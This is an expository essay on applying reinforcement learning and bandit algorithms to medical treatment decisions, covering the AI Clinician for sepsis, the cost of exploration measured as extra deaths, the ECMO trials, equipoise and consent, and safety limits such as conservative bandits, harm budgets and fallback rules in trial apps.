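# Reinforcement learning for treatment decisions: the risk of exploration, differences between patients, and off-policy evaluation

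## How a treatment rule is learned from patient data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. An algorithm uses numerical scores of how earlier decisions turned out to learn a rule for choosing the next one. Its best-known successes are in games and robotics, but treating an illness also involves a sequence of decisions. A doctor gives a drug, sees how the patient responds and decides again, and the full effect of a dose may not show until weeks later. Researchers have applied the method to insulin dosing, mechanical ventilation and, most prominently, sepsis in intensive care.

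Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Intravenous fluid, given through a drip, makes up for low blood volume. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and starting vasopressors if that fails. Patients whose blood pressure cannot be maintained with fluid alone are in septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when, and practice varies widely, which is partly why the problem attracts researchers who apply algorithms to large databases.

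*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The researchers took 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, and trained the system on a random 80% of them (13,666). They kept a second set of 79,073 admissions, from 128 intensive care units across the United States, for testing. For each admission, they divided up to 72 hours of data around the estimated onset of sepsis into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, covering age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, and fluids and drugs received. The researchers left out patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

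### States, actions, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort all the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. Two further states, death and discharge, end the sequence. The number 750 is a compromise, because more than about 1,000 groups would have left some with hardly any patients, while far fewer would have put quite different patients in the same group.

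An *action* is a treatment choice. In the AI Clinician, it is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next four hours. Each dose has five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The fluid levels are none, up to 50 mL, 50 to 180 mL, 180 to 530 mL, and more than 530 mL. The vasopressor levels range from none to above 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine or its equivalent per kilogram per minute. A *trajectory* is one patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and rewards.

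The *reward* is the number that scores what happens at a step, and designers use it to define the goal. The AI Clinician's reward is zero until the end of the trajectory, then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. (The second database had no 90-day figures, so the team used death in hospital there.) Critics suggested a quicker signal such as blood pressure. In reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cited trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but survival was worse. The critics still have a point, because a single score at the end carries little information about which of a dozen or more decisions mattered. When Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same task in *Position*, they switched to death in hospital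 to tie the outcome more closely to the treatments.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99, so a patient who survives after a 14-step trajectory has a return, counted from the first step, of 0.99¹³ × 100, or about 88. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process then runs for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which for γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, or 400 hours. This is far longer than the 72-hour window, so late deaths count nearly as much as early ones.

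A *policy*, written π, gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every state. The clinicians' policy, called the behaviour policy in the technical literature, is the pattern of treatment in the records. For example, if doctors gave a little fluid and no vasopressor in 60 of the 100 records for some state, the clinicians' policy gives that combination a probability of 0.6 in that state. The learned policy is the one the algorithm proposes.

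### Value and the Bellman equation

The *value* of a policy is the average return to expect from following it. For patients who start in state $s$, and with at most $H$ steps,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t \;\middle|\; s_1=s\right]$$

The value of state $s$ under policy π is the average total discounted reward that patients in that state would receive if all of them were treated by π until their trajectories ended. In the AI Clinician, where survival earns a reward of 100 and death earns −100, this value relates fairly directly to mortality. Without discounting, if 20% of patients die, the average return is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

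The *action-value function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same average with the first treatment fixed at $a$ and the policy followed from then on. With it, a doctor would know how similar patients fare, on average, if they are given a particular dose now and treated as usual afterwards.

Computing $Q$ directly looks hopeless. With 25 options at each of 14 steps there are 25¹⁴ possible treatment sequences, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and no hospital has seen more than a sliver of them. The way round is the Bellman equation, which breaks the long problem into single steps. The worth of a treatment now is the reward at the next step plus the discounted value of the state the patient reaches, averaged over the states that might follow:

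$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ is in state $s'$ four hours later, and $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. For example, suppose a low vasopressor dose takes 70% of patients in some state to a state worth 80 and 30% to a state worth 20. There is no reward yet because no patient has died or gone home. The dose's action value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If withholding the drug would send half of these patients to each state, its action value is 49.5, so the low dose is the better choice.

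This shortcut relies on the *Markov property*, the assumption that once the present state and treatment are known, the patient's earlier history adds nothing to the forecast. A problem set up this way is a *Markov decision process*. Gazi and colleagues point out that the assumption can always be made true by including the whole history in the state, though the resulting state description may be too large to use. With 750 clusters, the assumption is an approximation, and Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their data capture only part of a patient's true condition.

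To find the learned policy they first estimated the probabilities $P$ by counting. If 40 training records show a certain treatment in a certain state, and 10 of those patients were next in state $s'$, the estimate is 0.25. Then they ran *policy iteration*. It begins with a random policy, computes its values with the Bellman equation, switches every state to the treatment with the highest action value, and repeats until nothing changes. At that point the action values satisfy

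$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\bigr]$$

where the average over the policy's choices has given way to the best available choice. The output is a list with one pair of doses for each of the 750 states. On average it calls for less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressor: patients in the test database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and under the learned policy they would have been on them 30% of the time.

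Each of the 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and treatment has an effect to estimate. Komorowski and colleagues (in the 2019 reply) give an average trajectory of 14.42 steps, so the 13,666 training admissions hold roughly 197,000 recorded decisions, or between ten and eleven per combination. That would be too few for comfort even if doctors had spread their choices evenly, which they had not. The team therefore discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times and restricted the algorithm to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. Even so, Komorowski and colleagues report that the recommended treatment accounted for more than 5% of the doctors' choices in only 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 it accounted for 5% or less, which is at most 13 records in a state with the average of about 260.

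### Learning with and without new experiments

Classic reinforcement learning is *online*, meaning that the algorithm acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. *Offline* reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of records with no new interaction. The AI Clinician learned offline, from records of treatments that doctors had chosen years earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* explained that the AI "tries out a sequence of actions at random" and learns which ones lead to good results. These trials were calculations on a table of counts, and no patient received a random dose from the AI.

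A separate distinction concerns whose decisions produced the data. Data are *on-policy* if they come from the policy under study and *off-policy* if they come from another one. People often confuse the two distinctions because learning a new policy from old records is both offline and off-policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common online arrangement in which the algorithm stores experience from all its earlier policies, trains on the whole store, and keeps adding to it. Most of the stored data are off-policy, yet the algorithm can still test its latest policy. The Boston records, though offline, are on-policy when used to measure how well the clinicians' own policy works. Komorowski and colleagues did this by running through recorded trajectories, half a million of them with resampling, and after each step moving the estimate of $Q(s,a)$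 a little towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded state and treatment. The older term *batch reinforcement learning* usually means the same as offline, but a thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), avoids it because it can also refer to methods that collect new data one batch at a time.

An online algorithm that overestimates a treatment's benefit will eventually try the treatment and can correct its estimate from the result. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, an offline algorithm cannot test its prediction about a treatment that no patient in a given state received, and the error can remain in the final policy.

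### Dynamic treatment regimes

Statisticians had been working on much the same problem. They call a policy a *dynamic treatment regime*, a sequence of rules that each choose a treatment at one decision point from the patient's history so far. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) traces the search for optimal regimes to Susan Murphy and James Robins. The central calculation solves the Bellman equation backwards. It finds the best last treatment for every history, replaces the real outcome with the one predicted under that treatment, and moves to the decision before. The statistical approach differs mostly in scale and habit. Statisticians have tended to study a few decision points, keep the full history instead of a compressed state, and prefer regression models that a doctor can read. They also state the assumptions needed to use records in place of an experiment.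 Every treatment must have had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient (positivity, or overlap), and the recorded history must account for the factors that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Learning from the Boston database relies on these assumptions because its patients were not randomised. Where possible, statisticians satisfy both by design in a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, which randomises patients afresh at each decision point. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes one that randomly assigned cancer patients to one or five sessions of training in coping with pain, then randomised them again to a second intervention that depended on the first and on whether their pain had fallen by 30%.

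### Three difficulties

Komorowski and colleagues called their system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They had evaluated it only on the records of past patients. Later work, such as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed the system's suggestions to clinicians in patient scenarios. The reasons for caution also apply to other systems.

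Trying a treatment in order to learn about it puts the patient at risk. Gazi and colleagues list harm, burden and the chance that people will stop taking part, all of which limit how far an algorithm can experiment.

An optimal regime is the one with the best average outcome across a population, but patients differ. Wang and Tom observe that a treatment with a negligible average effect may still help a particular subgroup. Similarly, a policy can raise the average outcome while making some patients worse off.

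Evaluating a new policy before anyone uses it is difficult because the only data available come from treatments that clinicians chose. The more the new policy departs from their choices, the fewer patients there are whose whole course of treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen for them.

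## What exploration costs when the learner treats people

An algorithm that learns from its own decisions must sometimes choose a treatment other than the one that looks best so far. The *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, is the simplest setting that shows why. Each patient receives one treatment (an "arm"), the algorithm observes only that treatment's outcome, and the next patient arrives. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that an algorithm that always picks the first arm cannot know whether the second is better. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, distinguish learning, which means identifying the best treatment, from earning, which means treating the patients in the trial as well as possible. The two aims conflict because nobody can identify the best treatment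 without giving some patients the others.

Suppose that 30% of patients die on treatment A and 40% on treatment B. An algorithm that does not know this tries each treatment once, then always gives the one with the higher observed survival rate. If the first patient on A dies and the first patient on B lives, A's observed survival rate is zero and B's will always be above zero, so every later patient gets B. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this kind of early bad luck as the reason a purely greedy algorithm can keep losing at a constant rate.

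### Three exploration strategies

*Epsilon-greedy* choice picks a treatment at random with probability ε and otherwise gives the one with the best record. With ε = 0.1 and two treatments, 95% of patients get the favoured one, because half of the random picks also select it. The random picks ignore past results, so when there are several treatments, a very poor one is picked at random as often as one that is nearly as good as the favourite. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes that epsilon-greedy's losses therefore grow faster than those of the two more sophisticated methods, even with the best setting of ε.

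The *upper confidence bound* algorithm directs exploration towards treatments that few patients have received. It scores each treatment by its average result plus a bonus that shrinks as more patients receive it, for example $\sqrt{1/n}$ after $n$ patients, and chooses the treatment with the highest score. A treatment with 70% survival in 100 patients scores 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. One with 60% survival in 10 patients scores 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92, so the next patient gets the treatment with the lower survival rate. If that rate stays at 60%, the treatment keeps the higher score until about 25 patients have received it.

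William Thompson proposed *Thompson sampling* in 1933 as a way to allocate patients to treatments. The algorithm starts with a range of plausible success rates for each treatment and narrows the range as outcomes arrive. For each new patient, it draws one value at random from each range and gives the treatment with the highest draw. With two treatments, the chance of getting each one equals the probability that it is the better one. If the results so far make it 80% likely that A is better, the next patient has an 80% chance of getting A.

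Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. With 654 patients, equal randomisation produced 196 successes on average and Thompson sampling produced 220, close to the 229 expected if everyone received the better treatment. But in about 4% of the simulated trials, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to more patients than the better one, by a margin of over a tenth of all patients in the trial. With 200 patients, this happened in 14% of trials. Milder adaptive rules almost never did this, but they produced only about three more successes than equal randomisation, compared with 24 more for Thompson sampling.

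Villar and colleagues tabulate the *Gittins index*, which exactly solves one version of the problem of how much a patient should give up for the sake of information. In this version, each patient counts for 1% less than the one before. For an untried treatment whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the index is 0.87. The optimal rule would therefore give the next patient this treatment rather than one known to work 86% of the time, although the untried treatment has only an even chance of working. After five successes and five failures the chance is still even, but the index has dropped to 0.65 because there is less left to learn. The patient who receives the untried treatment takes a risk to provide information that benefits later patients.

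### Regret as extra deaths

*Regret* is the technical name for the total loss from not having chosen the best treatment every time. In the form that *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives, the regret after $T$ patients is

$$R_T=\sum_{k}\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the best treatment and treatment $k$, and $\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$ is the expected number of patients who receive treatment $k$. With death rates of 30% and 40%, the gap for B is 0.1. Regret is then the expected number of patients who die but would have lived if everyone had received A.

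Consider first an ordinary randomised trial that splits patients equally. Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of declaring one if it does not. The number of patients they need in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6)}{0.1^2}\approx 353$$

About 35 extra deaths occur among the 353 patients on B. The extra deaths stop after the trial if doctors act on the result.

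An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that already favours A gives B to 50 patients in every 1,000, which causes 5 extra deaths, compared with 50 per 1,000 in the equal trial. Because so few patients receive B, the learner gains little information about it and needs about 3,900 patients to reach the same power as the trial. By then it has caused about 20 extra deaths, fewer than the trial's 35. However, if ε is never lowered, the learner keeps giving B to one patient in twenty however strong the evidence becomes. Its extra deaths reach 35 after about 7,000 patients and keep rising.

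All this assumes that the learner favours the right treatment, A. If it favours B, it causes 95 extra deaths per 1,000 patients and passes the trial's total before its 400th patient. After 20 patients on each treatment, B's survival record will be at least as good as A's about three times in ten, so the learner may well start out favouring B. It can recover, because its random picks keep adding to A's record, but the correction may be slow because only one patient in twenty gets A while the learner favours B.

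Theorists have proved that better methods keep regret low in the long run, but that can take more patients than a trial enrolls. The standard guarantee for upper confidence bounds, which *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) sets out, limits regret with two treatments to roughly $8\ln(T)/\Delta$. For 1,000 patients and a gap of 0.1, that limit is about 553 extra deaths, while giving every patient B would cause only 100. The limit is lower than the number of extra deaths from giving everyone B only when there are more than about 7,100 patients. The method usually does much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee gives doctors planning a trial of a few hundred patients no useful limit on extra deaths.

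A deeper objection to regret as a measure of safety is that most guarantees concern the average loss per decision, which should shrink towards zero as decisions accumulate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an algorithm can meet this standard while making any number of mistakes, however harmful, provided they become rare enough. They propose multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, where catastrophe means any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. An avoidable 1% risk of death is small as an average loss, but a patient who runs it at each of 14 steps has only an 87% chance of surviving it. Upper confidence bounds are a form of what researchers call optimism, because they treat uncertain options as promising. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observes that optimism relies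 on later gains making up for early mistakes. That can work in a game, but not when an early mistake kills a patient.

### Why medicine is harder than a game

A program learning chess can lose a million games, and every new game starts from the same position. Plaut and colleagues note that the theory of online reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the learner returns to a starting state after each episode, as in chess. But treatment can cause irreversible harm, such as death or permanent brain damage. The algorithm can start again with a new patient, but this doesn't undo the harm to the previous one. Nor can the algorithm return to the moment before a dose to see what a different dose would have done.

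Results also come late. With a 90-day reward like the AI Clinician's, an intensive care unit that admitted ten patients with sepsis a week would treat nearly 130 more before learning the first patient's outcome. An algorithm that learned during care would have to choose treatments for all of them without that result. Robertson and colleagues point out that a trial cannot adapt if every outcome arrives after the last patient has entered. Moderate delays matter less, and in simulations power hardly fell when more than 60% of the outcomes were available by the end of recruitment.

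The supply of patients is limited too, and for a rare disease, most of the people who could ever benefit from a trial may already be in it. Medicine also changes during a trial, so a treatment assigned more often near the end can get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Robertson and colleagues describe a simulation with 100 patients and two equally good treatments, in which success rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. One bandit-based rule, combined with a standard statistical test, led to a false finding of a difference in almost 25% of trials instead of the intended 5%.

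Exploration requires many more patients when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. Two options at each of ten stages make 1,024 possible courses of treatment, and testing each on 353 patients would take more than 360,000 people. The Bellman equation makes it unnecessary to test every course separately, but the algorithm must still reach the relevant states and try the relevant treatments in them. With the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner would pick any particular unfavoured combination with probability 0.004. If a benefit depended on two such choices in a row, about one in 62,500 patients at a given starting point would receive both, and the Boston dataset has fewer than a third that many admissions.

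### The ECMO trial

In the early 1980s, a team at the University of Michigan had to weigh learning whether a treatment worked against giving it to every newborn who might benefit. The treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), is a form of heart-lung bypass in which a pump draws blood from a vein, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it to the body. The team had already reported on 55 dying infants treated with ECMO in three centres over nine years, 56% of whom survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) explain that they felt compelled to run a randomised trial but were "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients".

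They chose a method called *randomised play-the-winner*, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, the statisticians drew a ball to choose the treatment, then put it back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the treatment the infant had received, and if the infant died, they added a ball for the other one. Once they had added ten balls of one kind, all further patients would get that treatment. The method needs quick results, which the team expected because it was usually clear within days whether a baby would survive. To enter, babies had to weigh more than 2 kg at birth and have at least an 80% risk of dying despite the best conventional care.

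The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. After these results, the urn held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight draws were all ECMO, and all eight babies survived, which ended the randomisation. Two more babies then received ECMO and lived. In total, all eleven babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died. This imbalance was not surprising, because with the urn at three to one and every ECMO baby surviving, the chance of eight ECMO draws in a row was 3/11, or 27%. Bartlett and colleagues later wished that they had started with two or three pairs of balls, which would probably have put more babies in the control group.

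The team concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival", but others disagreed. Their main complaint, as Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, was that the comparison rested on a single control patient, who was also the sickest baby in the study. An exact calculation gave a probability of 0.051 for a result at least this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. The claim that most of these babies would otherwise have died therefore relied heavily on past experience, and another hospital had just reported that all 15 babies with a similar condition survived on a gentler form of ventilation. The number of survivors also depended on the length of follow-up. Bartlett and colleagues report that three of the eleven ECMO babies died later, two from conditions that nobody had diagnosed before treatment and one at 18 months after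 a brain haemorrhage on ECMO.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston decided they needed another trial. They split babies about equally between the two treatments, but only until four babies in one group had died. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 survived. In all, 28 of the 29 babies given ECMO survived. If that rate is a fair guide, ECMO would have saved most of the four who died on conventional treatment. But the trial also showed why a control group was worth having. At the same hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 similar babies had died on conventional treatment, a much higher death rate than the trial's four in ten, though the numbers are small.

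The statistician Donald Berry, in a comment published with Ware's paper, argued that the Michigan results and earlier experience had already shown ECMO was better, and that the Boston trial was unethical. Ware and a colleague had objected that the Michigan design would select ECMO half the time if the treatments were equally good. Berry answered that this figure averages over results that might have happened but did not. The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence, so more data of the same kind would not have ended it. I think Ware had the better case for a second trial, since one control baby provides almost no evidence about conventional treatment, but Berry was right that parents who believed the Michigan results had little reason to want their child in it.

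ECMO became standard practice for newborns, according to *The Story of ECMO*. But Robertson and colleagues blame the controversy over play-the-winner for the scarcity of trials that adapted to patients' responses over the next 20 years.

### Equipoise and consent

Randomisation may give some patients a treatment that turns out to be inferior. The usual justification is *equipoise*, a state of genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If this means that each doctor must be uncertain, Bartlett's team lacked equipoise before their trial began, because they expected ECMO to save nine babies in ten and conventional treatment one in ten. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed *clinical equipoise*, which requires disagreement among experts as a whole. Under this standard, a doctor with a firm opinion can take part in a trial as long as informed colleagues hold the opposite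 one.

Adaptive allocation strains the idea of equipoise, because the changing odds reflect growing evidence that one treatment is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* sets out one reading, in which the first favourable results disturb equipoise and oblige the investigators to shift the odds. But if the evidence is strong enough to require raising the chance of getting the favoured treatment from 50% to 80%, why should anyone still get the other one? The statistician Colin Begg calls the practice "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that equipoise has never required an even split of opinion. If 40% of experts would give a treatment to their own patients, and may properly do so, it cannot be wrong to let a trial assign that treatment to some patients. This answers the charge that unequal odds are wrong in themselves, but it does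 not justify letting an algorithm try a dose that no reasonable expert would give.

Members of ethics boards are also divided over unequal randomization. In a survey reported in *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, 46 members accepted it whatever the justification, 58 were sceptical whatever the justification, and 44 accepted it only for methodological or safety reasons.

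Consent is a separate problem. The Michigan team asked parents for permission only after the draw had assigned their baby to ECMO, reasoning that a baby assigned to conventional treatment would have received it anyway. Bartlett and colleagues argued that this spared distraught families a confusing choice and possible guilt afterwards. But the parents of the baby in the control group had no say in whether he took part. Ware's team used the same procedure with the approval of two review boards, though Ware conceded that withholding information from the control group's parents raised difficult questions. When the odds of assignment change from patient to patient, there is more to explain, and Robertson and colleagues note that people often don't understand or remember the basic facts of even ordinary trials.

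### The objection from everyday practice

Defenders of live learning can object that patients are already part of an experiment. Sepsis treatment, for example, depends partly on which hospital the ambulance reaches. Ordinary trials also give some patients the worse treatment, as in the example with 35 extra deaths. If chance already decides who gets which treatment, an algorithm that learned from the results would at least use the variation.

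Leaving treatment to habit can also harm patients. But a doctor who follows a local habit usually believes it is best for the patient, whereas exploration may deliberately give a patient what looks worse. Clinical trials do this only after a review board has examined the plan, and patients or their families can normally refuse to take part. Trials also use stopping rules to limit the harm. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) describe these rules in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* as a way to state in advance how much evidence would make further harm to participants avoidable.

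An algorithm could work under the same conditions, and would then amount to an adaptive trial. Technical limits on what it may try can add protection. However, Villar and colleagues point out that a rule for assigning treatments can guarantee that average regret falls to zero, whatever the true success rates, only if it keeps trying every treatment indefinitely. A trial with a stopping rule lacks that guarantee. It has a small chance of settling permanently on the wrong treatment, but it can stop giving patients a treatment that the evidence already counts against.

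## How learning on live patients is kept within limits

Researchers who let an algorithm learn while it treats people can limit which treatments it may choose, how likely each choice is, and how much total loss it may cause. They can also decide in advance what happens if the software fails. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, illustrates the simplest of these limits. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's algorithm, which Susan Murphy's group helped design. In the second version, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, the algorithm decides five times a day for 90 days whether to send a walking suggestion suited to the moment.

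### Limits on the choice and its probability

HeartSteps normally chooses between sending a suggestion and sending nothing, but it must send nothing if sensors indicate that the person may be driving. Restricting the algorithm to a *menu of acceptable treatments* guarantees that it never gives a treatment off the list, however promising its estimates look. In a hospital, the menu could exclude a drug to which the patient is allergic, or any dose above a set maximum. The protection depends on the designers having listed the right treatments for each state and on the recorded state being accurate. Even then, one treatment on the list may kill more patients than another, and the menu doesn't prevent the algorithm from choosing it.

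Designers can also put a floor and a ceiling on the probability of each choice. HeartSteps uses Thompson sampling, so it starts from the probability $p$, given the results so far, that sending a suggestion is better than sending nothing. It then sends one with probability

$$\pi=\min\bigl(0.8,\ \max(0.1,\ p)\bigr)$$

If $p$ is 0.97, the app sends a suggestion 80% of the time, and if $p$ is 0.02, it still sends one 10% of the time. Someone who is available at all 450 decision times therefore gets between 45 and 360 suggestions on average. Liao and colleagues wanted these limits so that researchers could later analyse the data in other ways, and so that the algorithm would keep learning if the effect of a suggestion changed. The effect had changed in the first version of HeartSteps, where a walking suggestion roughly doubled the number of steps in the next half hour at the start of a six-week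 trial, but increased it by an average of 24% over the whole trial.

A floor on each option's probability, like an ε that is never lowered, makes the algorithm keep giving an option that already looks worse. In HeartSteps, this means some unwanted messages, but in a hospital it could mean extra deaths. A floor is therefore defensible only where every option is acceptable for every patient who might receive it.

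### Staying close to standard care

A *conservative bandit* limits the total loss compared with a known baseline. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduce the idea in *Conservative Bandits* with a fictional company that wants to test new website designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In medicine, the baseline would be standard treatment. Call it treatment 0, let $\mu_i$ be the average reward of treatment $i$, and let $I_s$ be the treatment that patient $s$ receives. The constraint is

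$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\qquad\text{for every } t=1,\dots,n$$

where α is the fraction of the baseline's performance that the designers are willing to lose.

Suppose 70% of patients survive on standard treatment and α is 0.1. The expected number of survivors among the first $t$ patients must be at least 0.63$t$. Each patient on standard treatment adds 0.07 to the margin above this minimum. An untried treatment might save nobody, so the algorithm has to assume that each use reduces the margin by 0.63, and nine patients must receive standard treatment before a tenth can receive the new one. As results arrive, the algorithm replaces the worst case of zero with a cautious estimate of the new treatment's survival rate. Once that estimate passes 63%, using the new treatment no longer reduces the margin.

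Wu and colleagues' algorithm checks whether the treatment that the upper confidence bound method would choose could take the budget below zero. If it could, the patient gets standard treatment. They prove that this keeps to the constraint at every point with a high probability set by the designer. It adds some regret, and they also prove that no algorithm that meets the constraint can avoid this entirely. The proof assumes that each treatment's average result stays the same over time. In the simplest version, it also assumes that the average for standard treatment is known, though the method can be adapted to learn it. The algorithm also needs each result before it makes the next choice, which rules out outcomes as slow as 90-day survival.

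A loss that a company can absorb may be unacceptable in a hospital. With 70% survival, α = 0.1 permits seven extra deaths per 100 patients. Setting α at 0.01 reduces this to 0.7, but then 99 patients must receive standard treatment before anyone can try an unknown one. The constraint also pools results across patients, so earlier patients' good outcomes can offset later patients' risks. With α = 0.1, after 900 patients on standard treatment, the constraint would permit giving the next 100 a treatment that saves nobody, although 70 of them would have survived on standard treatment. Any sensible learning algorithm would abandon the new treatment long before then, but the constraint does not require it to.

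*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices based on individual characteristics. The method still compares results with the baseline's total, so gains in one group of patients can hide losses in another. Sequences of treatments are harder to handle. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that a learner cannot meet the strictest requirement, never to do worse than the baseline. It also notes that returning to the baseline policy may not immediately rebuild the budget. For example, a patient left in shock by an experimental dose will probably do worse on standard care than one who received standard care from the start.

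### A budget for harm

The conservative constraint uses one score for benefit and harm. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps them apart by giving each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. For insulin dosing, the cost might be 1 when a patient has an episode of severe low blood sugar and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c_t\right]\le d$$

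where $d$ is the budget. Doctors don't have to decide how many points of average blood sugar control are worth one severe episode. They only have to say how many episodes they would tolerate.

The solution keeps to the budget if the probabilities in the model are correct, but it may exceed the budget if an algorithm has estimated them from a few patients. An algorithm can also exceed the budget while it is still searching for a policy that meets it. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, earlier research had used limits on the return to narrow the set of allowed policies but had not enforced those limits during learning.

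Even a budget that holds exactly limits only the expected cost, which is an average, and any budget above zero allows some harm. Suppose that $d$ is 0.02, with no discounting and at most one severe episode per patient. A policy that gives every patient a 2% risk meets this budget, but so does one that gives a tenth of the patients a 20% risk and the rest none. Doctors could set a separate budget for each vulnerable group, such as people with kidney disease, but a small group provides little data for checking whether its budget is met.

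### Fallback rules

A *fallback rule* states what the system will do when the algorithm cannot make a choice or the data look wrong. Murphy's group used several in a trial of Oralytics, an app that sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth. The trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each person a message.

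Every morning, the system drew up a schedule for that day and the days after it, and each phone stored the latest version it received. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it used the stored one. If the system failed to produce a schedule, it decided whether to send each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss. The system saved damaged data but did not learn from them. The team needed all three rules. The algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024.

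These rules work only if the system detects the fault. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe faults that arose outside the algorithm. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had not waited long enough to collect its schedules. In MiWaves, a trial aimed at reducing cannabis use in 122 young adults, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm did not receive the change. As a result, one person got the choice meant for another.

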